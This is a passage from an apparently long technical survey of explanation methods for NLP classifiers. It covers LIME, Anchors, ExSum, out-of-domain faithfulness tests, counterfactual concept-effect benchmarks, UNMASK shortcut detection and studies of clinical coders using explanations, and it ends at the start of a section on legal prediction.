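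Averaging over a large collection of texts reduces random errors but does not remove a method's systematic bias. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on short sequences of tokens with random labels. Because the labels were random, the highest score should fall on each position about equally often over many texts and training runs. The researchers measured the deviation from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the deviation was 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.66 for plain gradients, which strongly favoured the start of the text. The classifiers may account for some of this deviation, but both methods explained the same classifiers, so the difference between the two values comes from the methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method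 and so did not reveal the bias.

Kamp and colleagues then trained the models to recognise statements about causes. They joined three such sentences and tested all six orders, so that the strongest signal came first, second and last equally often. For BERT, the highest score still fell slightly more often in the last sentence. Researchers should therefore shuffle the sentences before claiming that a classifier relies on the ends of documents.

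An average can also hide differences between groups of texts, as in Amoukou and Brunel's example of a model that switches between two rules. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) combines word scores separately for each dialogue act (the purpose of an utterance, such as asking or thanking). In every setting tested, removing the top words from these separate lists lowered the detector's confidence more than removing the top words from a single list. Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates a concept's effect on each question and on the whole dataset together.

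### Choosing which explanations to read

Instead of combining scores, a person can read a handful of explanations, but the impression then depends on which ones. Ribeiro and colleagues added a selection procedure to LIME called submodular pick. If $W_{ij}$ is LIME's score for word $j$ in text $i$, the importance of the word and the value of a set of texts $V$ are

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|},\qquad c(V)=\sum_{j\ \text{highlighted in}\ V} I_j$$

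Suppose LIME highlights "awful" and "dull" in review A, only "awful" in reviews B and C, and only "7/10" in review D, always with a score of size 1. The importance of "awful" is $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, and "dull" and "7/10" each have an importance of 1. If the reader has time for two reviews, the program picks A first because its highlighted words have the highest total importance, 2.73. It then picks D because B and C would add no new highlighted words. Choosing one text at a time like this always achieves at least 63% of the best possible total.

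Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. The classifier labelled 94.0% of newsgroup posts correctly but only 57.3% of pages from websites about atheism and Christianity. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Non-experts saw explanations of six posts from both classifiers and were asked which would work better in the real world. They generally chose correctly, and did so more often when submodular pick selected the posts than when the posts were random. In another test, non-experts marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each participant spent 3.6 minutes on a round on average. After three rounds, the classifier did much better on the websites.

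These results show that well-chosen examples help people notice a problem, but not how common the problem is, because the procedure selects examples for variety. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) set a stricter goal for machine learning in general. They look for a small set of local surrogate models that can together imitate the original model, and report that five are enough for many problems.

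### Rules with a stated precision

A word score doesn't come with a statement of where else it applies. In "This movie is not bad", LIME may give "not" a favourable score, and a reader might then expect the same in "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace the scores with a rule. An anchor is a set of words $A$ that almost guarantees the label as long as all of them are present:

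$$\text{prec}(A)=\Pr\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ contains }A\bigr)\ge\tau$$

Here $f$ gives the label, $x$ is the original text and $z$ is an altered version of it. The program makes these versions by swapping words for similar ones of the same part of speech. With $\tau$ set to 0.95, "not" and "bad" together formed an anchor for the label "positive" in an LSTM classifier.

Every text has an anchor, because keeping all its words guarantees the label, but such a rule is useless for other texts. The program therefore looks for the anchor with the greatest coverage, the share of altered texts that the rule applies to. It starts from an empty rule, adds one word at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. To save computation, it creates more altered texts only where the best candidates are still unclear.

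The 95% refers to variations of one sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule holds for 95% of real reviews containing "not" and "bad". *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a loan application. At some income levels, income may determine the decision whatever the applicant's age, while at others the decision depends on several factors together.

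Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on new cases, using three datasets of records about people and loans. The anchors predicted the model's output correctly in 93% to 100% of the cases they applied to, while LIME's formulas, applied to every case, were correct in 66% to 81%. However, an average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. For one model of criminal reoffending, the average was 4.8%, but ten anchors chosen by a version of submodular pick together covered about half the cases. The program built its variations from real records in these tests, and artificial variations of a sentence may be a worse guide to real texts.

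Anchors also made people more cautious. In one study, 26 students predicted what a model of income would output for new people, and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one LIME explanation, they made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After seeing one anchor, they made a prediction in 43% of cases and were always right.

The rules become long when a prediction is near the model's decision boundary. For a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had to include nine of his twelve recorded attributes. Separate anchors can also contradict each other. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) proposes merging and checking such rules for language models that grade answers. Each rule lists the concepts that supported a judgment and those that counted against it, and the method combines the rules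 into one graph.

### Measuring how far a claim holds

ExSum, the framework of Zhou and colleagues, turns a general claim about word scores into a rule that one can test. The rule has a condition $a$ and a predicted range $b$. For a word $u$ in a particular text, $a(u)$ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't, $b(u)$ is the range of scores that the rule predicts, and $e(u)$ is the actual score. Three numbers describe the quality of the rule:

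$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[a(U)]$$

$$\text{validity}=\Pr\bigl(e(U)\in b(U)\mid a(U)=1\bigr)$$

$$\text{sharpness}=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[P_E\bigl(b(U)\setminus\{e(U)\}\bigr)\mid a(U)=1\bigr]$$

$U$ is a random word from a random text, and $P_E$ is the share of all words in the collection whose scores fall in a given range. Coverage is the share of words that the rule applies to, and validity is how often its predictions about those words are correct. Sharpness is high when few words in the collection have scores in the predicted range. The formula leaves out the word's own score so that a rule isn't penalized for predicting a very common value, such as exactly zero.

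The dataset that Zhou and colleagues used includes a sentiment rating for each word, so they could write the impression from "memorable" as the rule that any word rated more positive than "memorable" has a score between 0.479 and 1. The scores are scaled so that the largest in the test set has size 1. The rule covers 1.6% of words and its sharpness is 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%, so it is almost always wrong.

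To reach a validity of 90%, the range has to run from −0.01 to 1. Sharpness then falls to 28.6%, because about 71% of all words have scores in that range anyway. The rule then amounts to little more than the claim that strongly positive words rarely count against a positive label. The first impression was still partly right, since strongly positive words were about 15 times as likely as the average word to score above 0.479, which only 0.2% of all words did.

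The claim that the classifier ignores stop words also fails. If "ignores" means a score between −0.05 and 0.05, it holds for 64% of stop words. Zhou and colleagues reached 90% by fitting different ranges to different words, which on average ran from −0.07 to 0.12. They attribute the skew towards positive scores to SHAP's masking of words, which produces ungrammatical sentences that the classifier rates less favourably. If they are right, the scores partly reflect how the classifier reacts to ungrammatical sentences.

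One rule describes only a small part of a classifier's behaviour, so ExSum combines several. If two rules apply to the same word, either one takes precedence or the prediction is the overlap of their ranges. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules with the help of 300 explained sentences and adjusted the ranges for a validity of about 90%:

| Rule for | Predicted range | Coverage (%) | Validity (%) | Sharpness (%) |
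|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2 | 89.5 | 65.1 |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2 | 91.6 | 83.5 |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1 | 91.9 | 40.0 |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2 | 89.9 | 71.4 |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.1 | 2.4 | 90.9 | 28.4 |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 (average) | 47.5 | 90.8 | 23.5 |
| Words without sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1 | 90.0 | 15.6 |
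| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4 | 91.2 | 11.3 |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7 | 91.7 | 31.4 |

On 1,910 other sentences, the nine rules together covered every word, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. Random words would have fallen in the predicted ranges about 74% of the time, so the rules did only 15 percentage points better. Although the classifier was 95.6% accurate, Zhou and colleagues could describe its word scores only vaguely, except for a few groups such as strongly negative adjectives.

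A predicted range can also depend on other words in the text. Zhou and colleagues studied a BERT classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They expected a word that occurs in both questions to get similar scores in each. About 90% of the time, the two scores were within 0.07 of each other when the classifier answered "different" and within 0.18 when it answered "same".

Zhou and colleagues also simulated the usual practice of generalising from a few explanations. In one method, they took the range containing the middle 90% of the stop-word scores in the sample and checked it on other sentences. Ranges from one random sentence had an average validity of 73%, but this varied widely from sentence to sentence. The average rose to 84% with ten sentences and 86% with 30. Another method averaged the observed range with a prior belief that stop words score between −0.05 and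 0.05. Its validity stayed between 56% and 58% however many sentences it used, because the belief was wrong. Choosing sentences by submodular pick gave worse results than choosing them at random. With ten sentences, it reduced the first method's validity from 84% to 72%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the under-representation of common words.

The rules describe scores, which may not be faithful to the classifier. If a tool gives every word a score of zero, the rule "every score is zero" has perfect coverage, validity and sharpness but reveals nothing about the classifier. ExSum is therefore useful only when the scores are faithful. It is also laborious, since Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours on each set of rules and had to choose in advance which properties of words to consider.

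### Texts from another domain

A classifier trained on film reviews may be applied to restaurant reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested whether explanations remain faithful in such cases. They trained BERT classifiers on each of six datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDb), Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They then tested the classifiers, without retraining, on the same dataset and on two others. They evaluated five attribution methods: attention, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

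They rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness so that high is good for both. Let $p(0)$ be the label's probability when zeros replace all the word vectors. As long as removing words lowers the probability, the measures are

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{p(r)-p(0)}{p(x)-p(0)},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus r)}{p(x)-p(0)}$$

For example, suppose the label has a probability of 0.9 for the full text, 0.7 for the highlighted words alone, 0.8 for the text without them and 0.5 for the blank text. Sufficiency is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and comprehensiveness is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

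Chrysostomou and Aletras expected both measures to fall outside the training domain, but in many cases they rose. This table shows comprehensiveness for two of the classifiers:

| Trained on | Tested on | Random scores | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | IMDb | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| IMDb | SST | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
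| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The measured faithfulness of integrated gradients rises on unfamiliar texts, but Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading because the measured faithfulness of random scores often rose as well. One possible reason is the rescaling. If the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar texts, $p(x)-p(0)$ is smaller, and the same fall in probability counts for more. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method outside the training domain only if it beats random scores there, and trusting it more the larger its lead.

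Comparing with random scores changes the conclusion for some methods more than others. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose in 8 of the 12 tests on other domains, but its lead over random scores rose in only 3, by 0.01 each time. Scaled attention always beat random scores, and its lead rose in half of the tests. DeepLIFT (0.25) and plain attention (0.22) did worse than random scores (0.27) when the classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments labelled reviews of pantry goods.

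Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, repeated the experiment with BERT classifiers trained to resist small changes in the input. They write that both measures were higher within the training domain except for Yelp, but their figures are more mixed. For the classifier trained on SST, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose from 0.56 on SST to 0.75 on IMDb and 0.70 on Yelp. Random scores stayed at 0.22 or below, so a rising baseline can't explain the increase. Both experiments used BERT, which is tiny by current standards, and they don't show what happens to explanations of today's large models in a new domain.

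The highlighted words changed with the training domain. For the review "Work great and sound good", classifiers trained on music or musical instruments relied more on "sound good", while a classifier trained on pantry goods relied mostly on "Work great". A list of a classifier's most important words therefore reflects its training domain as well as the texts it labels.

Select-then-predict models, which label a text from an extract alone, lost accuracy in new domains, as did models that read the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested one design that trains the selector and the classifier together. In 9 of 12 tests on other domains, its F1 score did not differ significantly from that of a similar model that read the full text. This is only limited reassurance, because each comparison rested on five training runs and sometimes both models did badly. For example, after training on IMDb,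 they scored only 47.2 and 41.0 out of 100 on Yelp.

A second design used attribution scores to choose the extracts and trained a separate BERT classifier on them. With the two best attribution methods, it matched the full-text model in 5 of 12 tests, but it sometimes failed badly. After training on Yelp with extracts chosen by scaled attention, it scored 59.3 on SST, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model. The more robust training that Li, He and colleagues used raised that score to 82.0. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were poor predictors of which attribution methods would produce good extracts.

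## Testing with edited texts what a model relies on across a domain

Instead of collecting word scores, one can edit many texts from a domain in the same way and record how the model's output changes. The sentence pairs in MNLI, a large training collection, show why such edits are needed. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and a classifier must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves the question open. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, examined a sample of these pairs. Of those with a negation word in the hypothesis, 53% were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others. An odds ratio expresses this difference as one number. If $p_1$ is the share of contradictions among pairs with the pattern and $p_0$ the share among the rest,

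$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The ratio here is 2.86, compared with 1 for a pattern unrelated to the label. Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives 2.86 as the figure for "never", but in their tables it is the figure for a list of 21 words that also includes "not" and "don't".

The odds ratio describes the sentence pairs, so it doesn't show whether a classifier uses the pattern. The classifier's predictions on those pairs don't show this either. If it labels 53% of the pairs with negation as contradictions, which is the true share, it may be reacting to the negation words or comparing the sentences correctly. Testing this requires removing the negation while keeping the contradiction. For example, if the premise is "The shop was open", the hypothesis can be changed from "The shop was not open" to "The shop was closed". A classifier that compares the sentences should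 still answer "contradiction", while one that relies on negation words should become less confident.

### The effect of a concept

Negation words are easy to list, but reviewers can express a concept such as good service in countless ways. Let $x$ be a text in which a concept has the value $c$, and $x'$ the text as it would have been with the value $c'$. The concept's effect on the model's output $f$ for this text is $f(x')-f(x)$. Averaged over a set $D$ of such pairs, it becomes the causal concept effect:

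$$\text{CaCE}(c\to c')=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\bigl[f(x')-f(x)\bigr]$$

The difference for one text explains a single prediction, and the average difference across texts explains the model's results across the domain. Comparing unedited reviews that praise the service with ones that criticise it could give a different answer, because restaurants with good service may also have better food.

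The difficulty is that $x'$ usually doesn't exist. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had people write it. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave the rest alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". This produced a collection of 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars. The table compares the average change in their ratings with the change in the ratings of a BERT classifier:

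| Aspect changed from negative to positive | People (stars) | BERT (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned, and the order is the same. But BERT's ratings depended about 45% more on service than people's did, a difference we could not learn from its accuracy.

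They then tested whether six explanation methods could estimate the effects without seeing the edited reviews. For example, TCAV finds a direction in the activations that separates texts with and without a concept, and measures how sensitive the output is to movement along it. ConceptSHAP divides the prediction among the concepts using Shapley values. INLP removes a concept from the model's internal vectors and records how the output changes.

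A simple baseline called matching did better than almost all of them. For the review with the rude waiter, it looks for another real review that praises the food, decor and service and doesn't mention noise, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two. Only INLP and S-Learner (a logistic regression on the four aspects) equalled it on any measure of error. The comparison favours matching somewhat, because it uses the value the concept changes to and predicted labels for the other aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP use neither.

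### Edits written by a language model

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used ChatGPT instead of human editors. Their prompt names the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed. The edits can be used to test any classifier because they come from an outside model, unlike the self-written counterfactuals discussed earlier. They compared the effects of ChatGPT's edits with those of the human edits in CEBaB on five classifiers, ranging from a small BERT to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.30, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the matching baseline and 0.66 for picking a random review with the concept's new value. Their matching method, trained on ChatGPT's edits, had an error of 0.52 and was up to 1,000 times faster than generating new text.

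They also proposed a minimum requirement called order-faithfulness: if a method ranks one concept's effect above another's, the true effect must be larger too. They proved that counterfactual methods meet it, but the proof assumes that the edited texts give the right prediction on average, which is the main thing in doubt.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, came to the opposite conclusion about edits by language models. They built three artificial datasets in which they knew how the concepts depended on one another. In one, equations generate an applicant's gender, race, age, education, work experience and other attributes. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, a template and some invented personal details. To create a counterfactual, they change one value, use the equations to update everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement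 with the same template and details. The other two datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence and forum posts about symptoms.

The table shows the average errors of four similar methods on both benchmarks. The errors in different columns aren't comparable, but the rankings are.

| Source of the comparison text | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's edit | 0.30 | 0.55 |
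| A text with the right predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The most similar text, by a general-purpose encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| The most similar text, by an encoder trained on the task | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The ranking almost reverses between CEBaB and LIBERTy. The method in the last row did no better than random selection on CEBaB but was the best on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that language models edit texts much as people do, so a benchmark of human edits rewards methods for that resemblance rather than for accurate explanations.

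The benchmarks also measure different effects, though. In the artificial job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through factors such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education too, and the reference effect includes that change. A language model that edits a finished statement can't determine how much the education should change. Someone checking a hiring model for discrimination may well want the effect of gender with qualifications held fixed, and the edits in CEBaB are closer to that. Matching also has an advantage on LIBERTy because the candidate texts come from the same artificial world. The reversal is good reason to distrust a ranking from a single benchmark, but it doesn't show that matching is better for real texts.

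The best method on LIBERTy ordered pairs of effects correctly only 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. At the domain level, GPT-4o's assessments of applicants depended most on work experience, education and race. The top three factors from the best method were education, work experience and age, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed race.

Toker and colleagues also report that demographic concepts had little effect on GPT-4o's predictions, which they attribute to training meant to reduce bias. Changing an applicant's age shifted GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by a total of 0.36, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa, a variant of BERT that had been trained on these applications. However, GPT-4o had not been trained on them, so it could not have learned the link between age and quality that the researchers had built in. In the nurse interviews, race also affected GPT-4o's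 predictions more than those of any of the other four models.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Someone must think of a concept before measuring its effect. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether other kinds of explanation could reveal a shortcut to someone who wasn't looking for it. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands. Earlier tests with shortcuts planted in text checked whether attribution methods found tokens that the testers already knew about. Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who has only images without the tag.

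For such images, the explanations did not reliably show that the classifier used the tag. Attribution methods also tended to highlight the tag when a classifier did not use it, so they could produce false positives.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median answer was 4 without explanations. Among participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, it was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them less confident in the classifier but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those who were warned, the median was 2 with TCAV and 3 with the other two kinds. All of these experiments used images, and shortcuts in text may be easier or harder to notice.

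Programs can search for unsuspected shortcuts instead. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) collects word sequences that often occur with a particular prediction, then places each one in other, neutral contexts. One classifier kept labelling texts that contained "because he's" as "negative", whatever the surrounding words were. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the program found every shortcut the researchers had planted. The test shows that a sequence is enough to produce the label, but not that the label depends on it in the original text, where other words might have produced the same result. The program also searches only for word sequences, so it can't find a shortcut such as the length of the hypothesis.

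### UNMASK

UNMASK tests the dependence directly by removing the pattern. It first shows GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and asks for surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. GPT-4o has to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so UNMASK can check every example for it without relying on a language model's judgment. The pattern for negation, for instance, checks whether the hypothesis contains one of the 21 words.

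For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. The program removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172. It then kept patterns with a statistically significant link to a label and an odds ratio of at least 1.5, if both also held on a separate 30% of the examples. After further filtering, it selected the ten best.

So far, the patterns describe only the data. The next step is to quickly check the classifier on examples where a pattern is present but suggests the wrong label. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the editing stage.

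GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the program records the change in the probability of the label $y$ associated with the pattern:

$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x)$$

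It counts the pattern as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each, with the same verdicts every time. Nine of the ten patterns were confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are five of the ten:

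| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Open | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
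| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

The two classifiers learned from the same sentence pairs, but only BERT's predictions depended on the fourth pattern. A reader who had only a list of the patterns in MNLI would conclude that both classifiers relied on it. A domain-level explanation therefore has to name the model as well as the domain, and a new model needs new tests even if it is trained on the same data.

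A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last row as evidence of this, but it is weak evidence. The shift for BERT was nearly as large as for negation words, and the test failed largely because it had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The researchers calculated that a test this small would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

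### No confirmed patterns for film reviews

For sentiment, the program tested eight patterns in IMDb reviews and five in shorter film-review sentences, and confirmed none of them. The patterns were lists of words such as "stupid", "crap" and "terrible", and removing these words changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. This experiment used only BERT, trained once on each dataset.

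The classifier may still have used "terrible". The edited reviews had to express the same opinion, so other words conveyed it, and the classifier evidently recognised those too. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because sentiment words express what the classifier is meant to detect and so are not shortcuts. But the list for IMDb contained no pattern for ratings such as "7/10", which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found to affect the labels of another BERT classifier. The failure to confirm any patterns therefore applies only to those that the program proposed.

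### Retraining without the shortcuts

Researchers can also use the confirmed patterns to improve a classifier. One method trains it alongside a small model that receives only the patterns, so that the main classifier learns what the patterns can't explain. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the resulting classifiers on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI itself fell by no more than 1.2 points.

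They also tested a classifier of toxic comments, which tends to make more mistakes on comments that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people. The program found patterns covering six of the eight groups that people had labelled in the data, without using those labels. Retraining the classifier's last layer on examples balanced by pattern and label raised BERT's accuracy on the group of comments it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used the human labels reached 70.1%.

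Most of this gain came without the editing stage. Balancing by all ten patterns that passed the statistical filters gave 70.7%, about a point less than using the nine that also passed a strict editing test. For sentiment, where the edits confirmed none of the patterns, the same retraining barely changed accuracy on IMDb. The edits seem more useful for deciding whether to retrain than for improving the result.

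### Large models and hidden factors

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar procedure to decisions on job, loan and university applications by seven larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts that might influence the decision. For each concept, the program then creates two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without. If the concept doesn't matter, the decision should flip about equally often in each direction. The researchers looked for concepts that shifted decisions but appeared among the models' stated reasons in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

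The search found factors that earlier studies had not tested. With QwQ-32B, for example, evidence of fluent Spanish raised the share of applicants invited to an interview by 4.0 percentage points. The search also found factors that were already known. Five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 points in at least one version of the gender test, and with Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised loan approvals by 3.7 points.

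These effects are small, and the 95% interval includes zero for a third of all detected effects. The results are also weak evidence that a model lacks a bias, because the program proposed concepts separately for each model, and the results table uses the same mark for concepts that had no significant effect and concepts that it never tested on that model.

Similar searches now cover reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers to identify six features that one such model seemed to reward, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

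### What else an edit changes

The measured effect of an edit includes the effects of everything it changes. In UNMASK, GPT-4o removes all the confirmed patterns in an example together, so the measured shift is an upper bound on the effect of each one. For toxic comments, removing religious terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, but some of those edits may also have removed insults. The large shift for shared words in MNLI is also hard to interpret, because avoiding shared words means rewriting most of a sentence, and an entailment between two differently worded sentences may be harder to recognise. Comparing these edits with equally extensive ones that keep the shared words would help to show whether the shift comes from the model's reliance on shared words or from the harder task.

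Language models also make changes nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a positive tone and subtracts 1 for typos. A positive answer with typos then scores 1. If GPT-4o makes the answer negative and corrects the typos, the new version scores 0, so the tone seems to be worth only 1 point.

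Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. If $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer $y$ rewritten to be negative, and $R$ is the score, the estimated effect is

$$R\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(\text{Re}(y,0)\bigr)$$

The second rewrite is positive and has no typos, so it scores 2, which is the correct 2 points more than the first rewrite. This works on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the tone. It would fail, for example, if GPT-4o made negative answers shorter than positive ones and the model gave longer answers higher scores.

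Rewriting twice can't correct an edit that changes too little. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a reviewer gives a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and calls it the worst movie. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating of 2. A classifier that relied on ratings would give both versions nearly the same score, and the test would wrongly suggest that it was insensitive to sentiment.

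## What explanations do for people in medicine, law, finance and moderation

The tests described so far compare explanations with the model they explain. An explanation can do well on them and still be useless to its reader, so researchers also study people who use explanations to make decisions.

### Medicine: checking a suggested code

Clinical coders read the notes from a hospital stay and give each diagnosis and procedure a standard code, which the hospital needs for billing. When a model suggests a code, the coder must accept or reject it. The natural way to explain the suggestion is to show the passage that supports it, so the coder doesn't have to search a document that may have 2,000 words.

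In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) compared the text highlighted to explain the output of several BERT-style models, trained on medical text, with the passages professional medical coders had marked as evidence. To explain each code a model assigned, they multiplied each token's attention weight by a score based on gradient times input, then highlighted the tokens above a threshold. LIME and Kernel SHAP take too much computation for this task.

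The test covered 61 discharge summaries with 586 marked passages. For the best model, the highlights contained at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, though exact matches were much less common. Of the complete misses, 46% were harmless because the highlighted words meant the same as the marked ones but came from another part of the text.

That model had learned from coders' marks where to place its attention, so some of the agreement came from its training. The 80% also includes codes that the model failed to predict. It predicted 374 of the 586, and in practice a coder would never see explanations for the rest.

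Agreement with coders measures plausibility, so a faithful highlight can score poorly. For shingles, the highlights sometimes included "acyclovir", a drug that treats it. A coder can't assign the code from the drug alone, since drugs have more than one use. But the model may well have relied on that word, and a coder who sees it highlighted knows to check the suggestion more closely.

Newer systems prompt a language model to quote its evidence before it assigns medical codes, as *From Documents to Spans* (2026) does. The quotation is easy to check against the notes, but it is a self-explanation, so other factors may have determined the code.

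How useful a highlight is also depends on who reads it. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, had six certified coders and two people without coding experience rate short extracts as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. The extracts came from 3,813 cases in which two versions of a system had predicted the same code. Extracts chosen by attention were better than those from a linear surrogate, and they helped the coders but not the lay readers. The study had only two lay readers, and all eight raters worked for the company-led project.

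Trials in more realistic conditions show that coders work faster with a model's help, but they don't show that explanations are the reason. *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a 40% reduction in coding time with a tool that shows attention heatmaps. The tool also suggests codes, retrieves similar cases and lets the coder adjust the threshold for suggestions, so the whole 40% can't be attributed to the heatmaps.

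A tool can save as much time just by suggesting codes. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 15 participants coded 300 notes with and without a tool that lists five to seven likely codes. The tool cut the median time for longer notes by 46%. Accuracy on those notes rose from 62% to 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that ten certified coders worked faster at the same accuracy over 13 weeks.

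### Law: predicting the outcome of a case

A lawyer deciding whether to appeal might consult a model that predicts court outcomes. The lawyer needs to know which facts and arguments the prediction depends on, and whether they are legally relevant.

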